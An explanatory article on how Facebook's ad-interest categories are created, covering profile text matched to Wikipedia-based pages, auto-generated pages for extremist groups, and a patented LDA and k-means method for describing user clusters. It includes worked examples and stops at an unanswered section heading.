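# How Facebook's ad-interest categories are generated from user behaviour, and why some name sensitive groups

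## What is an ad-interest category on Facebook?

An ad-interest category is a label, such as "Watches" or "Fast food", that Facebook attaches to some of its users and offers to advertisers as an audience. A firm that wants to reach likely watch buyers can pick the "Watches" label, and Facebook looks for users who have it, so the firm doesn't need to know who they are. Facebook's owner, Meta, makes its money by selling advertising, which brought in $35.6 billion in the first quarter of 2024 (Castleman and Korolova, 2024, *Why am I Still Seeing This*).

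González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018) reported in *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* that Facebook offered hundreds of thousands of labels. They found about 126,000 different labels on the accounts of some 4,500 users, with roughly 1,200 on the average account, and classed 2,092 of the 126,000 as sensitive. Employees probably could not have written and assigned all of these by hand, and software makes most of them. Meta has never published a full account of how the software does this.

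A Facebook page is a public profile for a business, band, cause or celebrity, and a page like is a user's click to show approval of it. Co-engagement means that the same people like, follow or click two things more often than they would by chance. A self-reported field is a profile entry that the user types, such as an employer or field of study. Detailed targeting is the part of Facebook's ad-buying tool where advertisers choose interests, behaviours and demographic traits.

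### One label, seen from both ends

If a user likes a watchmaker's page, Facebook's software may add "Watches" to that user's ad preferences, a list of interest categories that the user can open in the account settings. At the time of the study by González Cabañas and colleagues, hovering over a category showed one of six stock explanations for it, such as that the user had liked a page on a related topic or clicked on a related ad. Users could also add and delete categories, though very few knew they could.

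The same label appears in Ads Manager, the tool advertisers use to set up their campaigns. In the 2018 version, an advertiser chose a location, an age range and a gender, then picked interests. They could browse a menu with 14 top-level headings, such as "Shopping and fashion", or type any text into the detailed targeting search bar, which suggested related interests. Advertisers could combine all these settings, for instance to reach men aged 30 to 40 who live in Italy and are interested in fast food. Ads Manager then showed the Potential Reach, which was the number of registered users who matched these settings.

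Facebook (2021) announced that from 5 October 2021 it would begin replacing single numbers with ranges, including for its estimate of how many people belong to an interest category. Social Media Today quoted a warning from the company's help page that the estimates "aren't designed to match population, census estimates or other sources". The size shown for "Watches" is therefore a rough guide for planning a campaign and poor evidence of how many people care about watches.

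Each interest has a number in Meta's database as well as the name that advertisers see. Meta's *Targeting Search*, a page for software developers updated in February 2026, lists "Japan" as 6003700426513. Meta warns there that it may change an interest's name at any time, and advises developers to check the number instead.

### Naming, attaching and offering

Facebook creates an ad-interest category in three steps. It names the category by adding a label such as "Watches" to its database, attaches the label to particular users, and offers it for advertisers to buy.

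Each step can run without anyone making a decision, and each can fail while the other two work as intended. At the naming step, software might turn a slur that people have typed into a record of the same form as the one for watches. At the attaching step, a user who clicks a watch ad by accident may get a sensible label that does not fit them. At the offering step, it could be wrong to offer advertisers a label for a disease even if its name and membership are accurate. The antisemitic categories that journalists found on sale in 2017 had passed through all three steps.

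Meta's developer pages support this division, since they list a status for each targeting option separately from its name. Two of these statuses change only how the option is offered to advertisers. While Meta is phasing an option out, existing campaigns that use it keep running, but advertisers cannot add it to new ones. The other status lets advertisers use an option to include people but not to exclude them.

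The same separation between assigning a label and offering it to advertisers exists on the user's side. Users could delete a label in 2018, but by 2024, according to Castleman and Korolova, they could not fully remove a topic that Facebook had assigned to them. They could only mark it "See less". The label stayed attached, but Facebook's help page promised that advertisers would then be unable to target them through an interest in that topic.

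It is unclear how much humans check the categories Facebook offers to advertisers. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a review of ads that relies "primarily on automated tools" and usually finishes within 24 hours. The review may cover an ad's targeting information as well as its pictures and text, but it would not cover a bad label that no advertiser has used yet. Meta states in *Deprecated Targeting Terms* that it also continuously reviews the targeting options themselves and withdraws some.

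Advertisers can easily miss an odd or troublesome label because the menu they browse contains only "some interests", according to Meta's *Detailed Targeting*, another developer page. The rest presumably appear only when an advertiser types a similar term or accepts a suggestion.

### Inferred interests, stated traits and designed segments

Detailed targeting includes audiences that come from quite different sources. Meta lists thirteen types that a search can return, including interests, schools, college majors, employers, job titles, relationship statuses, life events, behaviours and income.

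An inferred interest is a guess that Facebook's software makes from what a user does. Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* lists preferences and interests as information "derived from other Personal Information", separately from information that users provide. One plausible basis for these guesses is co-engagement, where the same people like two topics. Meta's developer pages include a sample of the suggestions an advertiser might get after choosing "Basketball", among them netball, the Lakers, "watching movies" and "la biblia" (the Bible). A count of what the same people like could easily link the Bible to basketball, whereas sorting topics by meaning would not. This is a guess about the method, since the sample comes with no explanation.

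A stated trait comes from a self-reported field. Meta calls its targetable job titles "self-declared", and the sample results for college majors show "Physics" with 942,491 people and "Philosophy" with 701,271. Users supply the word themselves, and the software only has to collect everyone who entered the same one. The most notorious categories probably arose this way rather than through clustering, which groups similar users together.

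Free typing also tends to produce many entries that each cover only a few people. The search tool seems to handle these with a special rule for employers, job titles, majors and schools with fewer than 2,000 people. Meta's wording is unclear, but it most likely means that an ordinary search leaves these entries out because they are "less meaningful".

Some labels in the interest list are stated by users rather than inferred. One of the six stock reasons in the 2018 data was that the user had added the preference personally.

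Designed segments are audiences that staff define. Meta's *Advanced targeting* gives as examples the behaviour "All travelers" and the life event "Newlywed (1 year)". Names like these suggest that an employee wrote a rule, such as how long someone counts as a newlywed. The page also describes "broad categories" that Meta creates or permits for a particular advertiser's account, such as "Small Business Owners". The software stores these in a field named "user_adclusters", but the name is weak evidence that clustering produced them, because programmers often keep a name long after the thing it describes has changed. Facebook also used to offer ready-made segments from outside data companies, but it ended that programme after revising its data policy in April 2018, according to a Facebook help page archived in 2020.

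### What each kind of evidence can prove

A patent shows what Facebook's engineers had designed by the filing date, but not whether the company deployed it. Firms patent methods they never build, and lawyers draft the claims broadly enough to cover several versions of an idea. An engineering post or paper by Meta's staff is better evidence of what the company deployed, because it usually describes a system that was running at the time. Even so, the staff choose what to leave out, and the system may change within a year.

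Company statements include help pages, press notices and developer documentation. Developer pages are good evidence of what an advertiser can do, since outside programmers would soon notice if a documented command didn't work. They are much weaker evidence of how a label came to exist. Some parts are also out of date. The page that Meta updated in February 2026 still gives an exact audience of 68,310,258 for "Japan", more than four years after the company began replacing exact figures with ranges. According to the same page, a search does not return every available interest, so outsiders who count labels by searching will undercount them.

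Researchers can study ad-interest labels using data that users donate. González Cabañas and colleagues built a browser extension that estimated how much money a user was earning for Facebook and also collected the user's ad preferences. More than 6,000 people installed it between October 2016 and February 2018. Researchers can use such data to prove that Facebook attached a given label to real accounts, which they cannot do by searching Ads Manager. But people who install such a tool are not a random sample of Facebook users, and the researchers could not check the brief explanations Facebook shows beside the labels against its software.

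Experiments by outside researchers can establish cause and effect. Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 people, asked a randomly chosen half to mark "See less" on either parenting or body weight control, and compared the ads that participants saw before and after. Marking "See less" did not significantly reduce ads on those topics. Random assignment makes this a fair test of the setting, but the researchers could not see what happened inside Meta's systems, so their explanation that the setting has not kept up with automated targeting is a hypothesis.

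Another record comes from Meta's public archive of advertisements. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, combines this archive with a targeting dataset that Meta began publishing in May 2022. The dataset describes the audience each advertiser requested, but it covers only ads about social issues, elections and politics from August 2020 onwards, so an ordinary ad for watches would not be included. Researchers can use it to see whether a campaign targeted a certain interest, but not how Facebook assigned that interest to people.

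News reporters investigate more directly, by opening the ad-buying tool, assembling an audience and sometimes paying for an ad. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used this approach to show that advertisers could exclude ethnic groups from seeing an ad. This proves that an option was available on a certain day, but to explain how it got there, reporters have to rely on inference or on what the company will tell them.

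### The targeting tool in 2026

Detailed targeting still exists, but it has fewer options and less influence over who sees an ad. On 8 October 2025 Meta began merging interests into groupings. *Introducing Graph API v24.0 and Marketing API v24.0* (Jain, 2025) gives the example of an advertiser who searches for "Animal ethics" and now gets "Animal rights", which also covers a selection of related interests. Older campaigns could keep the retired options temporarily, but according to Meta's *Version 24.0* (2025), they would stop running by 15 January 2026 unless the advertiser removed or replaced those options. A single label in 2026 may therefore stand for several that researchers recorded separately in 2018.

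Advertisers can also no longer exclude people by interest. Meta removed exclusions from detailed targeting on 21 January 2025, citing 22% better performance without them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*).

The larger change is that an advertiser's choice of interest is only a suggestion under the setting called Advantage+ audience, and Meta's software may show the ad to anyone it expects to respond. Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, updated in June 2026, lists the limits the software must still follow: location, minimum age, language, and any list of people the advertiser has asked to leave out. The minimum age can be set no higher than 25. The setting is on by default for a new set of ads if the advertiser leaves age, gender and interests unchanged, or has already allowed the system to go beyond them. Advertisers who want stricter limits must choose whether to have it on or off.

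Switching it off does not always restore the old behaviour. Every campaign has a goal, which is the result Meta's software is designed to increase. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists 21 goals, including clicks, app installs, store visits and purchases on the advertiser's website, for which the company itself turns on expansion beyond the chosen interests. This expansion does not change the advertiser's settings for location, age, gender or exclusions.

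Facebook chooses who sees an ad from among the people the advertiser allows. This process, called ad delivery, draws on much more than interest labels. Castleman and Korolova mention past purchases, browsing, and the ad clicks of users whom the software rates as similar. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads.

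For a watch seller, the effect of choosing "Watches" depends on the campaign's other settings. If the seller asks for clicks, the label is a hint, and the software may also show the ad to people without it. Reach, the goal of showing an ad to as many people as possible, is not one of the 21 goals, so a seller who picks it and switches off the automatic settings should still be able to limit the ad to people with the label.

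## Where do the names of the categories come from?

Most of the names seem to come from text that users typed into their profiles and from the titles of Wikipedia articles that Facebook's software matched to that text. Software can also generate names for clusters of similar users through a separate process.

### From typed text to pages

In the mid-2000s, Facebook profiles had blank boxes for favourite films, music, books and interests, and the site stored whatever users typed as plain text. One person might write "ping pong" and another "table tennis", and the software did not link the two. An advertiser looking for players would have had to guess every name users had typed for the game.

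Facebook set up an Entities team whose first job was to turn profile text into structured data, according to The Next Web's *How Facebook’s Entity Graph evolved from plain text to the structured data* (2013). An entity is a database record for one thing, such as a band, a disease or a political party, to which software can link different spellings and pages. The team's work produced the entity graph, which by 2013 held more than 100 billion connections between people, places and things. Eric Sun, an engineer on the team, described the work in a company blog post in June 2013.

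Users first saw the change in April 2010. Boulton (2010), in *Facebook Links Profiles to Pages, Taps Wikipedia for Community Pages*, reported that Facebook would show users a box of suggested pages based on what they had already typed in their profiles. Users could accept all the pages or choose individually, and links to those pages would replace the text for hometown, education, work and interests. Facebook was also launching Community Pages, a new kind of page devoted to a topic, which at first displayed information from Wikipedia. Boulton cites a trade publication's figure of more than 6.5 million Community Pages.

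Facebook announced all this on 19 April 2010, the same day that three of its inventors applied for a patent on a very similar method. Given the launch, the company probably built something close to what the patent describes.

### How the software matches text to a page

The patent is Lee, Deng and Delorme (2013), in *Automatically generating nodes and edges in an integrated social graph*. Lee and colleagues describe a program that goes through the text users have already entered. It works roughly like this:

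1. The program cuts each entry into separate items, mostly at commas and line breaks, so that "weight lifting, hiking, playing pingpong, and foozball" becomes four items. It also tries corrected spellings, and it can expand "Godfather I, II, III" into three films.
2. It compares each item with a list of known concepts. Other software builds this list by crawling Wikipedia and Freebase, a public database of facts.
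3. It gives the best matches a confidence score, which depends on how closely the text fits and on whether the program had to change, add or remove words. It then looks for other concepts with the same score. If there are many, the score is misleading and the program rejects the match.
4. If a match survives and the concept already has a page, the program links the user to it. If the concept has no page, the program creates one first.
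5. If nothing matches, the program tries splitting the item at words such as "and" or "or". If that fails too, it may create a "fallback" page with the user's own words as its name.

Some items match several concepts equally well. "Jaguar" could mean the animal, the car maker or the Jacksonville football team. To choose between them, the software can check which box the user typed it in, or whether the same profile mentions football. Lee and colleagues also suggest using co-engagement, meaning which things the same people like. Someone who lists "Twilight, Harry Potter" probably means the film *Twilight: New Moon*, because many people who like Harry Potter also like that film. Here, co-engagement helps the software choose between existing names but doesn't produce new ones.

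A similar program handles new entries as the user types them. It might offer "weight lifting" after the letters "wei". If the user ignores the suggestions and saves "I love climbing in northern California", the software creates a new page, possibly after shortening the name to "Climbing in northern California". The design does not require an employee to approve the name first.

The news reports on Sun's post differ about what the fallback pages were. The Next Web reported that Facebook used Wikipedia to create millions of them for interests that fitted no existing page. VentureBeat reported that Facebook created them to store text it could not match to anything. Both may be right, since the patent covers creating new pages for both Wikipedia concepts and unmatched text.

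The source of a page's name matters for sensitive categories. Wikipedia's editors choose the titles of pages that come from Wikipedia, but a page made from unmatched text can have any name someone types, including a slur.

### Merging and deleting pages

According to The Next Web's summary of Sun's account, the team checked the fallback pages for duplicates by hand and deleted those that nobody had connected to. Lee and colleagues planned to have users do some of this work. A person who opened a fallback page would see a list of the closest known concepts, and if enough people picked the same one, the software would move everyone there and delete the fallback. They also describe a review, by software or people, that could merge a page called "I love Britney Spears" into the one for Britney Spears.

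A later patent, *Determining a community page for a concept in a social networking system* (Cathcart, Sagula and colleagues, 2015), keeps the duplicate pages but groups them under a single record. It was filed in November 2011, and Sun is among the inventors. The software compares details such as title, year and cast, so two pages for the film *Bridesmaids* that name the same lead actress would probably match. It then picks the best page in the group, preferring an official page, then one based on an encyclopedia article, then one made by an ordinary user. Someone who sees that a friend likes "Star Warz" may be offered the official "Star Wars" page to like instead.

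Cathcart and colleagues say that one reason for combining pages about the same thing into a single record is to help advertisers. With a single record, they can easily see how many people like a film and reach them all, which is hard when interest in it is scattered over a dozen pages.

The raw text was messy. VentureBeat cites a person who wrote "I only like movies with boobs lol" in the box for films. Sun's list of quality problems included film remakes with identical titles, shortened book names, obscenities and ASCII art (pictures made from keyboard characters). The team therefore knew by 2013 that offensive text was getting into the system. Sun also wrote that the graph was growing faster than the team could inspect it, and that the engineers were now focusing on automated ways to improve it.

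Deleting pages that nobody connects to would not have solved this, because a hateful page would remain if even one person was linked to it. Pages made from profile text will often start with such a link, to the person who typed the words.

### What an entity record holds

Each record has an ID number, at least one name and a category. *The natural language interface of Graph Search*, an April 2013 post by Facebook engineers, describes how the company's new search tool used these. The tool recognised more than 20 categories of entity, including cities, colleges and employers. If someone searched for people who live in San Francisco, the software identified "san francisco" as probably a city, found the matching record, and used its ID to look up residents.

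Interests worked in much the same way. Listing "surfing" as an interest linked a user to the page of that name. The engineers used WordNet, a database of related English words, so that a search for "surfers" would find that user too.

In the data that González Cabañas and colleagues collected, the ad preferences "Milk", "Leche" and "Lait" share one ID, so English, Spanish and French speakers can have the same interest under different names. Cathcart and colleagues describe almost the same arrangement for pages, in which a Spanish-speaking visitor to a profile would see "Beisbol" where the owner had chosen "Baseball". Many ad preferences also have a disambiguation tag, such as "Disease" or "Political Party", to distinguish things with the same name, and many belong to a broad topic.

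These similarities suggest that Facebook built its list of interest categories largely from the entity graph. Lee and colleagues mention targeted advertising as one use for the graph's information, which supports the idea. However, neither the patents nor the engineers' post explains how a page becomes an option in Ads Manager, and Facebook may have added filters or extra names at that stage.

If the tags came from the same database, Facebook could have used them to find sensitive categories. For example, an employee reviewing the disease categories offered to advertisers could have started with the records tagged "Disease". This search would have missed some sensitive categories, since a slur that someone had entered as an employer would presumably have been tagged like any other employer.

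It is unclear how much of this system is still in use. Meta (2026) describes its current advertising data as a graph of users and "ads entities", and says that interests inferred from engagement still play an important role. But the entities it lists are advertisers, products, services and campaigns, so this is weak evidence about whether the older topic records are still used.

### Why the list includes diseases and extremist parties

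Wikipedia covers subjects that other people have already written about, pleasant or not, so a list drawn from it will contain cancer, murder, religious sects and the Nazi Party as well as milk and baseball. Advertisers could therefore reach people interested in a disease by default, and someone at Facebook would have had to decide to leave the disease out.

That decision is difficult because many of these entries have an innocent use. A person who likes a page about a disease may be a nurse, a researcher or a donor rather than a patient. A filter that blocked the word "Nazi" would also remove entries for films and history books about the Second World War. The company would also have needed a filter for every language its users type in.

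Checking by hand would have been slow but possible. At one minute each, 6.5 million Community Pages would take about 108,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 54 people. González Cabañas and colleagues classed about 1.7% of the labels in their data as sensitive, so a reviewer would read around 60 labels to find a sensitive one. The larger difficulty was probably the one Sun described, that the list grew faster than staff could read it.

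### Employers and fields of study

An encyclopedia is much less help with employers, because most small firms have no article. If a user lists an employer that has no page, Facebook creates one for the entry to link to and names it with the words the user typed. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, described this process in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook's White Supremacist Problem*.

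Fields of study may work similarly. Lee and colleagues describe a profile section where users could type their employer, university and field of study. The names of the employer and college-major categories in detailed targeting probably came from those entries, with little outside correction. There is no public account of how Facebook filled the two lists, so this is inferred from the form of the entries and the pages that the software created from them.

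If a few hundred people type the same slur into the employer field of their profiles, software can count them without any clustering, just as it would count the staff of a supermarket. The antisemitic audiences that ProPublica targeted with an ad in 2017 probably arose this way.

Linking interests to encyclopedia pages catches some errors. A misspelt hobby usually ends up on the page for the correct spelling, and a joke may lose its link once someone corrects the match. An invented employer has no correct entry to link to, so it is more likely to stay as the user typed it.

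### Pages that Facebook created for extremist groups

The clearest evidence that Facebook turned typed text into named records comes from an anonymous whistleblower's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The whistleblower's lawyers date the filing to January 2019 in the National Whistleblower Center's *New Whistleblower Report Shows How Facebook, Contrary to Assurances, Is Creating Extremist*. According to the BBC's *Facebook 'auto-generated' extremist video*, the five-month study behind the complaint monitored the pages of 3,000 people who had liked or connected to organisations that the US government lists as terrorist groups.

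The Associated Press obtained the complaint and published its findings in May 2019, in a story that also ran as CBS News' *Facebook auto-generates celebratory videos with extremist images*. Facebook's software created business pages from the employment details in users' profiles, a function intended for professional networking. The researchers found more than 30 such pages for white supremacist groups, including "The American Nazi Party" and "New Aryan Empire". One man under indictment had listed his job as "stomp down Honky", and the software created a business page with that name.

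The page for al-Qaida in the Arabian Peninsula had 277 likes and displayed the group's Wikipedia entry and a photograph of the USS Cole, the American warship that al-Qaida bombed in 2000. The page combined typed text with an encyclopedia article, much as one would expect from the patent and the 2010 launch.

*Facebook still auto-generates Islamic State and al-Qaida pages* (Butler and Ortutay, 2019) reported that a second filing, made in September, identified almost 200 pages that referred directly to Islamic State, some listed as businesses and others as schools. One page, titled "I love Islamic state", had the category "political ideology". Lee and colleagues had planned for names of exactly this form in their Britney Spears example, so either Facebook never built that clean-up step or it failed here. The National Whistleblower Center counted 191 of the Islamic State pages as still active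 on 11 September 2019.

Facebook replied that people cannot post or comment on auto-generated pages, and that it removes any that break its rules, though a spokesperson told the agency that it "cannot catch every one". People could still like the pages, which gave recruiters a list of possible sympathisers. The whistleblower's researchers looked at 63 accounts that had liked the page for Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian militant group, and confirmed that 31 belonged to real people in Syria.

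In 2020 the Tech Transparency Project searched Facebook for 221 white supremacist groups, using lists from two American organisations that track hate groups. It found 113 of them, with 153 pages in total. Facebook's software had created many of those pages after someone listed the group as an employer. The Tech Transparency Project repeated the search in August 2022 with 226 groups. According to UPI (2022), 37% were still on Facebook, with 119 pages in total.

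Engadget's *Facebook still has trouble removing white supremacists, study says* reports that 24 of the pages in the 2022 count, about a fifth, were auto-generated. Users had listed the groups as employers or interests, which suggests that unmatched interests could still produce new pages twelve years after the launch. These counts probably understate the problem, because the researchers searched only for names on their lists and would have missed an invented one such as "stomp down Honky". They also cover pages, not advertising categories. A page for a banned group shows that software had named the group, but not that advertisers could target the people who liked the page.

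Meta responded to the 2022 count by saying it was "working to fix an auto generation issue" that had affected a small number of pages, according to The Day's *Facebook bans hate speech but still makes money from white supremacists*. The following month a US senator asked Chris Cox, a senior Meta executive, about a page for a white supremacist prison gang. Cox answered that "we wouldn't have put this page up ourselves". The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* responded that Facebook had created the page and had been generating such pages for more than a decade. Cox may have meant that no employee would have chosen to publish it, which is probably true, but the company's software could create pages without an employee deciding to.

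## How can a computer find groups in page likes and name them?

Software can group users who like similar pages, then describe each group using the names of pages its members tend to like. Facebook patented a method for this. The words in each description come from existing page topics, but the software picks the combination, so it can describe a group that no employee or user had in mind.

Arnoux and Powell (2016) describe the method in the patent *Formation and Description of User Subgroups*. Facebook applied for the patent in December 2012, and the US patent office granted it in May 2016. The method is meant to help advertisers understand the people they want to reach.

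### Measuring whether two pages share an audience

Page likes can be represented as a table with one row for each user and one column for each page. A cell contains a 1 if the user has liked the page and is blank otherwise. Almost all the cells are blank. The example user in the patent has liked four out of 6,000 pages. A blank doesn't mean the user dislikes the page, since most people never come across most pages.

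The simplest measure of co-engagement in such a table is lift, which is the number of users who like both pages divided by the number expected by chance. Suppose that out of 10,000 users, 500 like a page about hybrid cars, 400 like a page about renewable energy, and 100 like both. If the likes were unrelated, 5% of the 400 renewable energy fans, or 20 people, would like the hybrid car page, because 5% of all users do. The lift is therefore 100 ÷ 20 = 5. A lift of 1 means no connection, and a lift below 1 means that people who like one page are less likely than average to like the other.

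Counting shared likes without this correction would give too much weight to popular pages. If half of the 10,000 users like a famous singer, 200 of the 400 renewable energy fans should like the singer by chance alone. If 220 do, the lift is only 1.1, even though this pair of pages has more than twice as many shared fans as the hybrid car pair.

Lift is unreliable for small pages. If two pages have two likes each and one person likes both, the lift is 2,500, because only 0.0004 shared users are expected by chance. Software that uses lift therefore needs a minimum number of shared likes, which an engineer has to choose.

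Facebook gave advertisers a figure of this kind, called affinity, in a tool named Audience Insights. In 2020, Facebook advertised the tool as a way to learn about the people connected to a business's page and find more people like them. Social Media Examiner, a trade website for marketers, gives the example of an audience that was 87.8 times as likely as the average user to like the page of Mari Smith, a marketing consultant. The tool sorted its results by affinity by default.

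But lift compares only two pages at a time. With 6,000 pages there are about 18 million pairs, and nobody could pick out groups of users from a list that long.

### From 6,000 topics to 600 interests

The patent's method starts with a list of topics. The software can build this list by identifying the subject of each page that users visit, keeping the 6,000 most common subjects, and choosing the most visited page to represent each one. For "Toyota Prius", this might be Toyota's official page for the car. Alternatively, employees can write the list themselves.

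Comparing users by these 6,000 pages would miss many similarities. If one person likes only the Toyota Prius page and another likes only the Toyota Camry page, their rows in the table share no likes, even though both pages are about cars. Arnoux and Powell therefore use software to replace the 6,000 pages with about 600 broader interests, such as "automobile". Each user then has an interest vector, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the user is associated with each interest. The example user with four likes ends up with two interests.

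The software learns which topics belong together using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a type of topic model that Blei, Ng and Jordan described in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). A topic model explains many observed items by a few hidden themes. People mostly use LDA to sort documents by the words in them, but Blei and colleagues also tested it on collaborative filtering, which means predicting what someone will like from other people's choices. For page likes, the software treats each user as a document and each like as a word.

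LDA starts from what *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities* calls "an imaginary probabilistic recipe" for producing the data. Each theme is a list of pages with a probability for each page. A theme about managing blood sugar might give 50% to a page about insulin pumps, 35% to one about low-sugar recipes and 15% to one about running shoes. Each user has a mix of themes, such as 80% blood sugar and 20% exercise. To produce a like, the recipe picks a theme at random according to the user's mix, then a page according to that theme's probabilities.

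The recipe is useful, even though nobody decides what to like this way, because software can work backwards from it. The software starts with the actual likes and looks for the themes and mixes that most plausibly produced them.

The themes come out as numbered lists of probabilities, without names. Usually a person reads the most likely items in each list and writes a label. *The recipes of Philosophy of Science*, a study of eight decades of articles in one academic journal, calls this step topic interpretation. Arnoux and Powell do not explain how the software would identify a particular theme as "automobile", but it doesn't need to, because the final descriptions use the names of page topics instead.

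### How Gibbs sampling finds the themes

There are far too many possible combinations of themes for a computer to try them all. Arnoux and Powell suggest collapsed Gibbs sampling, which improves a random guess a little at a time:

1. The software assigns every like of every user to a theme at random.
2. It takes one like, ignores its current theme, and draws a new one. The draw favours themes that are common among the same user's other likes and themes in which the same page is common.
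3. It does this for every like in turn and goes through the whole dataset many times, until the overall pattern settles.

Suppose the software is reconsidering one user's like for low-sugar recipes. Three of this user's other likes are in the blood sugar theme and one is in the exercise theme. Across all users, low-sugar recipes make up 60 of the 2,000 likes in the blood sugar theme, or 3%, and 30 of the 3,000 likes in the exercise theme, or 1%. The software multiplies the user's count by this share for each theme, which gives 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 for blood sugar and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for exercise. Blood sugar is nine times as likely, so the software chooses it with a probability of 90%. The full calculation also adds a small constant to each count so that the software can still choose a theme that has no likes yet.

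The random assignments soon form a pattern because each choice affects later ones. Once a few likes for insulin pumps and low-sugar recipes from the same users are in one theme, other likes for those pages become more likely to join them. The word "collapsed" means that the software tracks only which theme each like belongs to. Afterwards, it can count these assignments to work out each user's mix of themes and each theme's list of pages.

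Gibbs sampling is fairly easy to program, which *Secure latent Dirichlet allocation* gives as a reason for using it. However, two runs with different random starts can produce somewhat different themes from the same likes.

### Sorting users into groups

Once each user has an interest vector, the software can sort users into groups. Arnoux and Powell suggest k-means, a common clustering method in which k is the number of groups, usually chosen by a person. The software starts with k provisional centres and assigns each user to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its users and sorts everyone again, repeating this until nobody changes group.

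Here are five invented users and two interests. I named the interests to make the example easier to follow, but the software would identify them by number.

| User | Blood sugar | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Dan | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Eve | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose k is 2 and the software starts with Ana and Cara as the centres. Ben joins Ana's group, and Dan and Eve join Cara's because their numbers are closer to hers. The average for blood sugar is now 0.875 in Ana's group and about 0.32 in Cara's. Cara's figure of 0.65 is closer to 0.875, so she moves to Ana's group. The averages become 0.80 and 0.15. Nobody else moves, so the software stops.

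A group's centroid is the average of its members. For Ana, Ben and Cara, it is 0.8 for blood sugar and 0.2 for exercise, which doesn't exactly match any of them. Arnoux and Powell treat the centroid as a made-up user who represents the whole group. They also describe a version that gives more weight to members close to the centroid, so that people at the edge, such as Cara, affect the group's description less.

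The patent also allows different ways of measuring how similar two users are. One is the dot product, in which the software multiplies the two users' figures for each interest and adds the results. This gives 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 for Ana and Ben, but only 0.18 for Ana and Eve. In this example, the dot product leads to the same two groups.

An average can be a poor summary of a group. If half the members care only about chess and the other half only about fishing, the centroid combines both interests, though no member has both. More groups would probably separate the two halves, but the software won't add them unless someone raises k.

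### Turning a group into a description

To describe a group, the software works out which pages the group's made-up user would be most likely to like. It first estimates how popular each page is among people with each interest. In the patent's example, 552 out of 10,000 sample users have interest number 17. They have 2,612 likes, of which 46 are for topic number 12. The software sets the probability of that topic's page at its share of these likes, which is 46 ÷ 2,612, or about 1.76%. The page's share of people is higher, at 46 out of 552, or 8.3%.

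The software then combines these probabilities across all the interests:

P(page | user) = the sum, over all interests, of P(page | interest) × P(interest | user)

The vertical bar means "given", so a page scores highly if it is popular among people who share the group's strongest interests. The patent estimates P(interest | user) with a separate statistical model, but a simple example can use the centroid's figures instead.

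Finally, the software joins the topics of the highest-scoring pages into a description. Arnoux and Powell give the example of a car maker that sees a group described as "Toyota Prius", "Renewable energy" and "PBS", the American public broadcaster. The firm might conclude that the group's members care about the environment, and show them an ad about the environmental benefits of its hybrid cars. The software only lists the topics, and the firm infers what they have in common.

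Ranking pages by probability rather than lift is one weakness of the formula. If a famous singer's page gets 3% of the likes within every interest, it will outrank a specialist page with 1.76% and may appear in every group's description. Sorting by affinity, as Audience Insights did, largely avoids this.

### A description that points to an illness

The same arithmetic can produce a sensitive category. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the centroid's weights are 0.8 for blood sugar and 0.2 for exercise. Suppose there are only three pages, with these probabilities:

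| Page | Given blood sugar | Given exercise | Score for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pumps | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41 |
| Low-sugar recipes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.31 |
| Running shoes | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.28 |

If the software uses the top two topics, the description is "Insulin pumps, Low-sugar recipes". Most people would think of diabetes, though the software only counted likes, no employee wrote such a label, and none of the three users stated an illness. A filter that looked for the names of diseases would not block this description.

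The description doesn't prove that anyone in the group has diabetes. Ana may have a diabetic child, and Ben may work for a firm that makes insulin pumps. Cara could be a runner who is cutting down on sugar. An advertiser would see the same two topics for all of them.

Dan and Eve's top two topics are "Running shoes" and "Low-sugar recipes", which suggests people who want to keep fit. "Low-sugar recipes" appears in both descriptions, but it only hints at an illness when it follows "Insulin pumps". An employee who checked the topics one at a time could approve them all without realising what they would suggest in combination.

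Small changes can also alter the result, even when the likes stay the same. If the centroid were 0.7 and 0.3, running shoes would move into second place, with a value of 0.345 against 0.29 for low-sugar recipes, and the description would be "Insulin pumps, Running shoes". If k were 1, the software would put all five users in one group and describe it as "Running shoes, Insulin pumps".

### What people still choose

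Although nobody writes the final description, staff make several choices that affect it.

A group's description depends partly on the vocabulary, since the software can only use topics on its list. If staff had barred "Insulin pumps" from descriptions, the group would have been described as "Low-sugar recipes, Running shoes", with the same three members. A list of the 6,000 most visited topics would leave out rare subjects without anyone deciding to, but it might well include a common disease.

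Staff also choose the number of interests. The patent's 600 is only an example, and no formula gives the right number for every dataset. The researchers who analysed the philosophy journal initially settled on 200 themes after several trial runs. With too few themes, diabetes and dieting might merge into a general health interest, and adding more would make them more likely to separate.

The number of groups matters for similar reasons, and statistical tests can help choose it. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), a study of people who compare chatbots, used silhouette analysis, which checks whether users are closer on average to members of their own group than to those of the nearest other group. Of the different numbers of groups tested, three gave the best result for the study's 115 users. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) proposes a test in which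 one language model names each cluster of user biographies and another uses the name to guess which biographies belong there. Too few clusters lead to vague names, while too many are hard for people to use.

Someone must also decide how many topics go into a description. Arnoux and Powell allow either a fixed number or a percentage of the number of users in the group. Using a percentage would give larger groups longer descriptions. With three topics instead of two, the diabetes description would also include "Running shoes", making it slightly less obvious.

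An engineer could make all of these choices without looking at a finished group. The patent includes no step in which an employee approves a description before an advertiser reads it.

### Does this method produce Facebook's interest categories?

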